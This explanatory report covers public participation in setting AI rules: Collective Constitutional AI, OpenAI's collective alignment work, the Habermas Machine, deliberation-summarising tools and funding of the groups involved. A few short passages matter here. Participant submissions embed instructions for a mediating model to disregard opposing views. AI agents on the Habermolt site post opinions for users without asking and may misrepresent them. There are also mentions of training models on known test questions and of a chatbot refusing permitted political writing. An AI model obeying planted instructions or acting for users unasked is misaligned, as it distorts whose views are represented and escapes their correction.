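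The Collective Intelligence Project concluded from its work with OpenAI and Anthropic that "democracy can do a good job deciding how to govern AI". The OpenAI exercise does not support so strong a claim, because its participants made no decisions. Anthropic's project is better evidence because it produced a model that researchers could compare with another.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic had already developed Constitutional AI, a way to train a model on written principles. The model writes two answers to the same request. A second model reads one principle, such as an instruction to choose the more respectful answer, and picks the answer that better fits that principle. Thousands of these choices train a scoring system, and the first model learns to write answers that score well. Because the principles are in plain English, members of the public can write them.

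In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) sought input into an AI model's rules from 1,002 American adults. A survey company matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race. The researchers excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. They did not expect the filter to cause much bias, since a survey found that 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. That figure implies that 42 percent had not, and those people would also encounter chatbots at their banks and clinics.

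Participants used a version of Polis that required them to cast 30 votes before adding their own statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per person. Moderators then cut the list to 275 statements, mostly by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant. They removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity because the model, a 2023 chatbot, had no way to do so. Many models can now send emails and operate other software, so the public's opinion on this point would be useful today.

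Participants cast about 38 votes each, covering roughly 14 percent of the remaining statements. As in other large Polis conversations, the opinion groups were therefore based mainly on averages filled in for missing votes. The software found two groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus, the product of the estimated agreement in each group. They accepted statements down to a score of 0.723, which gave them 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They chose the cutoff to get lists of similar length, so that the training would work and the models would be comparable, rather than from any view about how much agreement a rule should have. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the statements fell below the cutoff.

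*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the method as a step toward more democratic AI but also as a kind of majority rule. The method is stricter than majority rule, because neither group's agreement can exceed 100 percent, so a product of 0.723 requires at least 72 percent agreement in each. But a minority spread across both groups could still lose on every statement, including the ones it cared about most. Huang and colleagues gave every accepted principle equal weight, although they thought some probably mattered more to people than others.

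The researchers merged similar statements and reworded the rest as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They did not ask participants what the model should do when two principles conflict, which left those decisions to the model.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution appeared in Anthropic's, which drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, presenting all sides and making answers easy to understand, including for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles described good behavior to encourage, while Anthropic's list had more about bad behavior to avoid.

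### What the public constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and compared the two models. They kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random starting values.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
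| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The two models were equally capable. People found Anthropic's version very slightly more harmless, by a margin that was only just statistically significant. It led by 22 points on the Elo scale, a rating based on wins and losses, which means it won about 53 of 100 comparisons. The paper is inconsistent, however, because its table labels the same score "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.

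The clearest difference was in social bias. The test uses questions that can't be answered from the text provided. For example, a passage might mention two job applicants, one of whom uses a wheelchair, followed by the question of which one was unsuited to the job. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model shows bias if it relies on a stereotype instead. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age, race and religion. The improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

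The public model was also worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People may well want an assistant that stays out of politics, even if it reflects their own opinions less well. The public model was more willing than the other model to answer questions of fact. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

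In a speech on SayIt, Tang said that the people's constitution had produced a model as capable as the experts' version and "even more fair". The test scores support this if "fair" means low social bias. They are weaker evidence that the public's particular choices made the difference. The researchers removed repetition from the public list but not from Anthropic's, in which "harmless" appears six times. Some of the change in behavior may therefore come from how the lists were written. The experiment also had only one model for each constitution, so it can't show how much the scores would vary by chance.

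No one directly measured whether the model followed its principles, either. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle. Participants whose statements were included in the constitution therefore could not find out whether the model followed them.

Very little of the public constitution seems to have reached a product. In its documentation for Claude 3, a family of models released in March 2024, Anthropic says it added one principle, about respect for disability rights, as a result of this research. Participants had asked for answers that were "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Public input did change a commercial model's rules in this case, but Anthropic chose which principle to add, and it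 was one of dozens.

### OpenAI's grants and the moral graph

In May 2023 OpenAI announced a grant program, Democratic Inputs to AI, which gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to help set rules for AI. The Meaning Alignment Institute ran one of the projects with 500 people chosen to represent the US population. They considered difficult requests, such as one from a user who wants advice about an abortion.

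The Meaning Alignment Institute asked participants what a person should pay attention to when advising a woman considering an abortion, and then which of two considerations was wiser in that situation. A vote on the chatbot's answer would probably have split along familiar lines. A participant might start from obedience to a rule, for example, and later judge it wiser to help the woman understand her own reasons. Each judgment adds an arrow from one value to the wiser one, and the values that many arrows point to become guidance for the model. *OpenAI x DFT* calls the result a "moral graph" and reports that it helped bridge disagreement on divisive subjects. But the method assumes that people can recognize the wiser value even when they disagree about the underlying question. An opponent of abortion may not accept that helping someone explore her reasons is wiser than following a moral rule.

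After the grants, OpenAI formed a team called Collective Alignment to collect public views on its models' behavior and, as OODA Loop reported, to build a system for "encoding" those views into its products. The team's largest published study came out in August 2025.

### The 2025 collective alignment study

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries reviewed examples of model behavior. Roughly a third lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each saw 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, gave their reasons and wrote criteria for a good answer.

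To compare participants' preferences with the Model Spec, which they had not read, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Their preferences matched this ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

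The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would score 50 percent. OpenAI acknowledged that the reasoning model had also learned from earlier data about human preferences, so its agreement with participants may have come partly from that training rather than from the Spec.

The researchers drafted possible changes to the Spec in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model read the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it would bring the rankings closer to people's preferences. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote the changes. The automated method could handle far more people, but it missed subtleties. In one conversation, for example, only the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice an indirect hint of suicide. OpenAI then reviewed both sets of proposals internally. Nobody asked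 the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, describes a change that OpenAI adopted and the two main proposals it did not adopt.

| Subject | What participants favored | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Allowing it | Adopted a clearer rule, under which such content is allowed whatever the topic, politician or party, unless it exploits people's characteristics to manipulate them |
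| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Allowing more of it | Not adopted, because of the risk of political targeting on a huge scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Allowing it | Deferred, although OpenAI agreed in principle, until it had done more work on safeguards |

The adopted change clarified something the Spec already broadly allowed. OpenAI did not adopt the two proposals that would have permitted more. When it announced the results, it said it was less likely to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules, which neither developers nor users can override.

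OpenAI had a good reason to reject tailored political content. One persuasive message to one voter looks harmless to a study participant, but a campaign could produce ten million of them. OpenAI admits that the study asked for individual reactions and did not ask people to consider such effects. The study therefore measured participants' first preferences, and OpenAI's staff deliberated on their own. Participants in a mini-public could have heard the argument about scale and then said whether they still wanted the change.

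### A dataset of public criteria

OpenAI returned to the same responses in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the criteria that participants had written and rated. The dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. Each criterion has a rating from −10, for something the model should avoid, to +10, for something it should do. Hitzig had earlier helped invent quadratic funding.

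The full dataset preserves disagreement. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is that it should explain the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps, for each request, up to four highly rated criteria that do not conflict. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the participants' dominant views, so it loses some of the minority opinions the full dataset was meant to keep.

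Either version can be used to score an answer. In the full version, a criterion's weight is proportional to its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one rated equally highly by a single person. To test the scores, the researchers showed new answers to 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, putting about three quarters of the pairs in the right order.

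Anyone can use the data to measure how far a model's answers are from what these participants wanted. Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's, so a low score does not mean a model has broken OpenAI's rules.

### Global Dialogues and Weval

The Collective Intelligence Project has also moved from single assemblies to regularly measuring public opinion on AI. In each round of its Global Dialogues, about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions online, write comments and vote on one another's comments. The repeated rounds can show how opinion changes as people gain experience with AI, which the 2023 assemblies could not. The dialogues also include countries that most company studies neglect, though only people with internet access can take part.

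Weval, the project's evaluation platform, lets outsiders write tests of how AI models should behave. A group of midwives, for example, could write down the questions that pregnant women ask them and the points that a safe answer should include or avoid. They would not need permission from an AI company. The platform puts the questions to models from many companies, uses other language models to grade the answers and publishes the results. The graders can make mistakes, particularly in languages they handle poorly, and the quality of a test depends on the people who write it.

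Neither project can make a company do anything. The Collective Intelligence Project writes that, more generally, oversight of AI exists in principle but "usable leverage remains limited".

### The constitutions and specifications of 2026

The public's influence on the newest rules is hard to trace. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* introduced a document that explains at length the reasons for the company's intentions. The document itself, *Claude's Constitution*, is described in its text as "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and credits many contributors "at Anthropic and beyond", along with several Claude models. The outside contributors may be experts whom the company consulted rather than a representative group with a vote.

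The new format also makes the 2023 method harder to use. Participants could not write an 84-page explanation of good character through a Polis conversation, where they submitted one-line principles that went into a list almost unchanged. Developers could still ask people to comment on a draft or to judge how the model handles difficult cases, as OpenAI did.

Some critics object to how few people write the document. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, criticized the small group of Anthropic employees who shape Claude's ethics. People of any politics could share the concern.

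In March 2026 Anthropic published a study of what nearly 81,000 Claude users hoped for and feared from AI, about 80 times as many people as took part in Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says they came from 159 countries. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the team behind the study uses its findings to change Claude's behavior. However, the participants were all customers who had chosen to respond, and they described their own lives and wishes instead of proposing or approving rules. For example, many wanted more time away from work, which does not tell Anthropic when Claude should refuse a request.

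OpenAI still presents public input as part of its process. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the company is investing in collective alignment to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". That is a lot to expect from a survey of 1,000 people whose results go through internal review. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and support for human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

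### Company control and outside checks

The main objection to all these programs is that the companies choose the questions and make the final decisions. OpenAI selected the requests in its 2025 study and decided which changes to accept. Anthropic's project covered how a chatbot should behave, but not whether the company should build a more powerful one. Huang and colleagues wrote that their own work did not give the public a voice in how AI companies govern themselves, and that it could do harm by drawing attention away from the need for one.

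Supporters can reply that published rules let outsiders check a company even when it makes all the decisions. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a 2024 commentary on the first version, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a public specification shows whether the company intended a particular answer. If a chatbot refuses to write a speech praising a senator, for example, the refusal is a fault under the rule that OpenAI reworded after its survey. Without a published rule, nobody outside the company could tell whether the refusal was a fault or a policy. Legislators can also use the text to say exactly what they want to change.

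Outsiders do make these checks. Five days after OpenAI published the October 2026 Spec, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it line by line with the previous version, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found that OpenAI had moved a principle about controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level of the Spec to one that users can override. He also complained that many of the new examples had obvious answers and would not help a model with difficult cases.

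A check of this kind can show that a company has broken or weakened a rule, but not that the public would have wanted the rule, and it gives nobody the power to restore it. Its effect depends on whether the company fears bad publicity, new laws or the loss of customers. A company can also train its models to do well on public test questions it has already seen, so these tests work better when independent groups keep writing new questions.

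The companies could answer the objection better without giving up control of safety rules. OpenAI could show its final proposals to the original participants before adopting them, and either company could promise to publish a reason for each proposal it rejects, as Barcelona did with its city plan. OpenAI partly did this in 2025 when it explained its decisions on political targeting and erotica. Participants who disagreed had no further say, but they knew what the company had decided and could dispute its reasons.

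## AI systems that mediate deliberation

In its 2025 study, OpenAI had an AI model read people's comments and draft changes to its rules. Facilitators at a citizens' assembly similarly listen to everyone, look for common ground and write it down, but one facilitator can serve only a small group. Researchers have built AI systems to write statements for a group to approve and to sort thousands of comments into topics. A few systems also predict what people would say if asked.

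### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question:

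1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats the process to produce several winners.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the one that comes top.
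6. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements. The participants rank those too, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. It keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote, but it is still a form of majority rule. If three of five members rank a statement first, it wins even if the other two rank it last. Any compromise therefore has to come from the statements the language model writes and from the critiques.

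The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. These mediators were trained and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 percent longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

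The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person changing sides in every five discussions. Agreement did not rise in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, views also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may account for more of the effect than the AI does.

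Minority views made up 29 percent of opinions on average. They received 29 percent of the weight in the first statements and 36 percent after the critiques, according to software that placed each text on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". People's own opinions, however, more often moved toward the majority. In groups that started out divided, the majority grew in about 30 percent of discussions and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.

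Most of the 5,734 participants were volunteers from an online research platform, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI tools for deliberation, describes them all as a representative sample. Only the 200 people in a separate "virtual citizens' assembly" were chosen to match the UK population. They met online for three weekly sessions in 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them.

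| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly also had no expert testimony, which real citizens' assemblies hear. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine does not inform participants, so if all five members of a group share a false belief, their statement may repeat it.

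### Criticisms and later designs

Some critics reject the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to aim at consensus. A group may have good reasons to finish an hour's discussion still divided, and training a system to maximize approval does not reward that outcome. Tessler and colleagues answer that a statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account. This is a good answer for a group writing a report, but less so for one that has to make a decision.

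*Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the website of Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen relationships among people who take part in democracy. Participants in the Habermas Machine exchange no words with one another, which protects shy people from social pressure but gives nobody a chance to build trust.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports an experiment in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. An assembly on AI policy that used AI this way might therefore include too few skeptics.

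Later researchers have mostly tried new designs instead of repeating the original comparison. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), 164 people each played a seller in a dispute with a buyer. They had a GPT-5 mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. An AI program always played the buyer, so the experiment cannot show how well a mediator reconciles two angry people.

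In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, DeepMind's Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that a system seeking the approval of a very large group might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. The design could still hurt a scattered minority. If two people at every table want a night bus, that makes 200 residents, but their request could be dropped from all 100 table statements before anyone counts them.

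### Turning comments into topics and claims

Sensemaker, the free tool that Bowling Green used, organizes a conversation without trying to produce one agreed statement. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* describes how a language model identifies topics, sorts participants' statements into them and summarizes the statements together with the votes. A statement can belong to several topics, and organizers can supply the main topics. Jigsaw told Tech Brew (2025) that the tool had cut the time to compile a report from months to minutes.

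Talk to the City, from the nonprofit AI Objectives Institute, is designed for longer answers, such as survey responses in people's own words. According to the institute's *Talk to the City* page, it groups similar arguments and produces summaries and charts. It arranges people's claims in a tree of topics and subtopics.

Suppose a resident writes, "The last bus leaves at six, so I had to drop my evening class." Such a tool might file her comment under transport, then under evening service, and record the claim that buses should run later. She did not say that, and she might prefer an earlier class. Readers can notice that the claim differs from her comment only if the report links each claim to the comment it came from.

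Polis's developers began testing language models for similar work in 2023. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), they reported promising summaries from Anthropic's Claude, but the limit on how much text it could read at once reduced their quality. The team also considered having a model predict missing votes instead of filling the gaps with averages, but both methods would invent votes that participants never cast.

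The automatic checks in such tools catch only some errors. According to Jigsaw's code reference, Sensemaker tries again if the language model returns an invalid response, but a false summary can still be valid in form. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes leaving a group out of a summary from misstating its position. A link to the original comment can expose a misstatement, but to find an omission, someone has to compare the summary with all the comments, which is work the tool was meant to save.

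*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured omissions on a large scale. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 language models summarize them. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated some of the summaries. Ordinary language models' scores never correlated with these human ratings above 0.4, so the researchers trained a model to do the scoring, but it reached only about 0.48.

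The summaries improved until a model had about 100 opinions, after which more opinions made little difference. The summaries also represented minority views less well. In a follow-up with 1,000 opinions on tariffs, summaries scored up to 0.08 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for people who believed most Americans disagreed with them. That gap is about the same as the difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models. On an open-ended question about AI, the gap was only about 0.02.

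The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content. Summaries underrepresented these too, but of all the people who either expressed such an opinion or reported holding a minority view, fewer than one in ten did both. One person, for example, gave the rare answer of using AI to brew kombucha but did not report holding a minority view. Asking participants whether they feel overlooked would therefore miss many people whose opinions a summary underrepresents.

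### Several statements, with a guarantee

Several statements may serve a deeply divided group better than one. In generative social choice, a language model writes a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the population. The statements may contradict one another. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proves that the list meets a formal definition of fair representation if the model performs its tasks perfectly.

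Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, one for every 20. The model first writes a statement that would get the highest possible ratings from a group of 20. The system assigns the statement to the 20 people who like it best, sets them aside and repeats the process with the rest.

The guarantee applies to any group of 20 or more people. If some possible statement would capture all their views at least "very well", then at least one member must be matched with a statement that captures their own view at least that well. This is stronger than the guarantee Halpern and colleagues proposed for Polis, because it covers every statement anyone could write, not only those participants submitted. It is still modest, because in a group of 20, the other 19 could be poorly matched.

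In a pilot on abortion policy, the system used the answers of 100 Americans to write five statements. The researchers then showed the statements to 100 new people and matched 20 of them to each one. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". This is impressive for a subject on which a single consensus statement would probably have little content.

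When the model predicted how people would rate a statement they had already rated, it was off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) showed in *Generative Social Choice* that if every predicted rating can be wrong by up to one point, the guarantee weakens by two points, so a group that could have had a statement rated 5 may get one rated 3. They also proved that no other method could do better with equally inaccurate predictions.

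Their version limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would make the views look equally popular, so the new rule gives the nine people nine tenths of the space. The researchers tried it on the comments of 41 people from an earlier Polis conversation in Bowling Green. It scored 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 when they just asked GPT-4o for a proportional summary. These scores came from another GPT-4o procedure, not from the residents. Its ratings matched only weakly with those of the GPT-4o procedure that helped choose the statements, so at least one of the two must often have been wrong about what residents thought.

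### Simulated participants

The Habermas Machine predicts people's rankings, but people still vote on the results. Simulated participants would replace those votes as well. Researchers build these simulations, sometimes called digital twins, from a person's survey answers, an interview or just a demographic profile.

One of Boehmer and colleagues' comparisons gives a hint of when this might work. They gave GPT-4o only the subject and asked it to write the range of people's opinions. For reviews of an obesity drug, its invented list scored 3.15, not far below the 3.39 for the list based on real reviews. For Bowling Green, Kentucky, its list scored only 2.54, the worst of the five methods. GPT-4o was probably trained on much more text about weight-loss drugs than about what Bowling Green's residents want fixed.

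*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public website where an AI agent interviews each user, keeps notes and then joins discussions on the user's behalf, often without asking first. The site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions at the time of the study. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike (average similarity score 0.75) than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.65). Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions in one discussion began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. The agents may have been giving the language model's default response to a topic instead of their users' views.

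Users can correct anything their agent writes, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents ever did. The rest may have been satisfied or may never have looked. A correction changes only what the agent writes in future, so someone it has already misrepresented in 20 discussions has to find and fix each error.

Low and colleagues object that in a pure simulation of deliberation, the people a model imitates cannot see, approve or correct what it says for them. Greater accuracy would not resolve this objection, just as a landlord who correctly predicts that a tenant would sign a new lease still needs her signature. Deliberation is also supposed to change the people who take part, and people learn nothing from a debate between their simulations. Simulated participants seem more suitable for preparing a real assembly, for example by revealing that a question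 is confusing.

### Who controls the mediator

Whoever runs an AI mediator chooses the question, the model and the rule for combining opinions. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Palomo Hernández argues that these choices contain political judgments about what deliberation is for. The operator of the Habermas Machine, for instance, could replace majority rule with a rule that picks the statement whose strongest opponent dislikes it least. The same opinions might then lead to a different statement.

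Bias can also be unintentional. Tessler and colleagues note that the language model may write a slanted set of candidate statements, or that the smaller model may predict the preferences of people who write in nonstandard English less accurately. Participants can reject a finalist they dislike, but they never see the candidates that lost the simulated election. Participants can try to manipulate the system too. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gives examples of submissions that cite overwhelming expert support and include instructions for the model to disregard opposing views.

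DeepMind's researchers tested for bias and found that 96 percent of the group statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions, and that groups did not shift significantly more toward a position when the machine's statements leaned that way. But the second test used only the 200-person assembly, so it could easily have missed a small effect. A slant too small to detect in 40 groups could still matter if a government used the same system across a country.

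AI judges are not yet reliable enough to do this checking. Low and colleagues asked two of them whether a statement written to be specific or an ordinary one better represented each participant. One judge preferred the specific statement in 26 percent of the clear cases and the other in 87 percent, so the conclusion of an auditor who used only one judge could depend on which one they chose.

A more direct test would be to show participants the system's predictions so that they can correct them during the discussion, as Tessler and colleagues suggest. An auditor could also reverse the sizes of the majority and the minority and see whether the statement changes to match, or give the same opinions to models from several companies. These tests require access to the opinions and the software, both of which DeepMind has published for the Habermas Machine. People Powered's *Using AI after a participatory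 process finishes* reports that many commercial products show their AI analysis only to the organizers, so participants cannot tell whether the software has interpreted their views correctly.

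## Who builds and pays for these tools

Whoever runs a consultation platform or an AI mediator makes many choices that participants never see, so it matters who employs the builders. X built Community Notes and Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, each with its own money. Polis and much of the research on plurality come from a small number of nonprofits, university projects and corporate research teams. These groups rely mainly on grants, and several work closely with AI companies.

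| Organization | Origin | Leading people | Money and size | Work in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational Democracy Project | Nonprofit since 2018 | Colin Megill | Gifts and grants; spent $549,000 in 2024 | Maintains Polis |
| Jigsaw | Began as Google Ideas in 2010 | Beth Goldberg, among others | Google | Offers Sensemaker as free software |
| Plural Technology Collaboratory | Founded by Weyl at Microsoft Research | Weyl | Microsoft | Publishes research and proposals |
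| Plurality Institute | Co-founded by Weyl in the early 2020s | Weyl (chair), Rose Bloomin | Nonprofit | Brings researchers together |
| Civic AI | Project at Oxford; first conference in March 2026 | Tang, Caroline Green | University project | Develops principles for AI |
| Collective Intelligence Project | First assemblies in 2023 | Divya Siddarth | Foundations and Google | Runs Global Dialogues and Weval |
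| RadicalxChange | Founded by Weyl in 2018 | Jess Scully | Revenue of $1.86 million in 2024; lists three staff | Tests voting and ownership schemes |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | Led by Aviv Ovadya since March 2024 | Ovadya | Nonprofit; lists a team of 11 | Prepares citizens' assemblies for decisions on AI |

### Polis and its finances

Polis began as a company, and the nonprofit Computational Democracy Project has continued its open-source work since 2018. The project employed six people in 2024, according to its tax filing, republished on the charity-accounts website Siviq. By then, more than 600,000 people had used the project's main site and cast over 15.8 million votes. The Collective Intelligence Project estimates that one in-person deliberative poll costs $1 million to $2 million, enough to fund Polis for roughly two to four years.

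The project's income is uneven. It received about $830,000 in 2021, $400,000 in 2022 and only $64,000 in 2023, when it spent $472,000 more than it took in. In 2024 it received nearly $2.4 million. The public version of the filing omits donors' names, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 2024 money came from one donor or many. At the end of 2024 the project had enough money to continue spending at the same rate for almost four years. Governments that use Polis may eventually provide a steadier income, since a 2026 preview of The Computational Democracy Project's new website lists a product called Polis Pro and a pricing page.

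Google is an important partner. In 2024 the project connected Polis to a Google service that flags toxic statements for moderators, and ran a pilot with Jigsaw for the Bowling Green consultation. Google could withdraw the service or stop developing Sensemaker, but Polis itself would survive because it has an open-source license and several governments already maintain their own versions. The Digital Public Goods Alliance lists Polis as a verified digital public good, last evaluated in January 2026 (*The Computational Democracy Project*).

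Anyone may repair the software under its open license, but the license doesn't provide money for that work. The programming error that affected which statements Polis showed lasted about 16 months. A larger staff might have found it sooner.

### Research groups

Weyl's group at Microsoft mostly produces papers and proposals. *Plural Technology Collaboratory* argues that the world spends enormous sums on making AI more capable and a small fraction of that on the institutions that have to adapt to it. The group's projects include social media that show where communities agree, technology designed with religious groups, and a market in which AI companies would pay for the data they train on.

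The last of these would cost AI companies money, so working for Microsoft has not kept Weyl from ideas the industry may dislike. This is weak evidence of his independence, however, because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the principle in 2018.

The Plurality Institute connects academics in fields from computer science to political ethics with people in industry and government. A related network at Harvard, GETTING-Plurality, holds online workshops on draft research. It is based in a lab named after the political theorist Danielle Allen. Tang and Green's Civic AI project at Oxford has published principles and held a conference.

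### Conveners

The Collective Intelligence Project ran its first assemblies before it was a charity. RadicalxChange acted as its fiscal sponsor, accepting grants on its behalf. The Ford Foundation's *RadicalXChange Foundation LTD* records one such grant, of $100,000, in June 2023. The project gained its own charitable status in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. The project's staff also helped found two teams at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, one on AI's effects on society and one on AI and democracy.

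This arrangement makes RadicalxChange look larger than it is. It spent $2.36 million in 2024, according to Siviq, but $1.03 million of that was a grant to the Collective Intelligence Project. Another $350,000 paid for a documentary about Tang, who was one of RadicalxChange's directors. That left less than $1 million for everything else. Its net assets fell by almost half during the year, to $477,000.

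Cause IQ's *Program areas at Radicalxchange Foundation* lists a single $400,000 grant in 2023 for both the film and the Collective Intelligence Project from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Other supporters included the Rockefeller Foundation, which gave $200,000 for work on property rights.

By September 2026 RadicalxChange had a new executive director, Jess Scully. It described itself as the "connective tissue" of the movement and listed projects including a debate about housing density in Sydney and an effort by 500 Indonesian newsrooms to bargain jointly with AI companies.

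Ovadya's AI & Democracy Foundation has a narrower purpose, which is to have citizens' assemblies ready to make the decisions AI requires when someone is willing to hand them over. Ovadya, who wrote *Bridging Systems* with Luke Thorburn, thinks politicians and companies have strong incentives not to make these decisions, partly because they would have to give up power. The foundation's team members have designed or led more than 30 deliberations for governments and public utilities. With another nonprofit, DemocracyNext, the foundation also organizes a network of people who build or study technology for deliberation, according to its *For funders*.

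### Money and people from Ethereum

Buterin is the clearest connection between these groups and d/acc. He was a director of RadicalxChange in 2024, along with Weyl, Tang and Allen. The post was unpaid, and the filing lists his time as half an hour a week. He and Weyl have also written together on digital identity, and re:publica's speaker biography *Glen Weyl* describes Weyl as Buterin's "most frequent intellectual collaborator".

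Tang spoke in November 2026 at Devcon, the Ethereum Foundation's conference for developers. According to Devcon, the audience submitted questions and voted on them, and Tang sorted them under the six Civic AI principles. One question for the whole session was whether a community should write its shared norms into code or rely on people to uphold them.

Some of the groups have also borrowed d/acc's language. The University of Oxford's *Civic AI* uses the phrase "accelerating decentralized democratic defense as AI advances", which is very close to Buterin's definition. Gitcoin's 2026 plan, which Goverland reproduces, lists d/acc, privacy and open source among the causes Gitcoin wants to build coalitions around.

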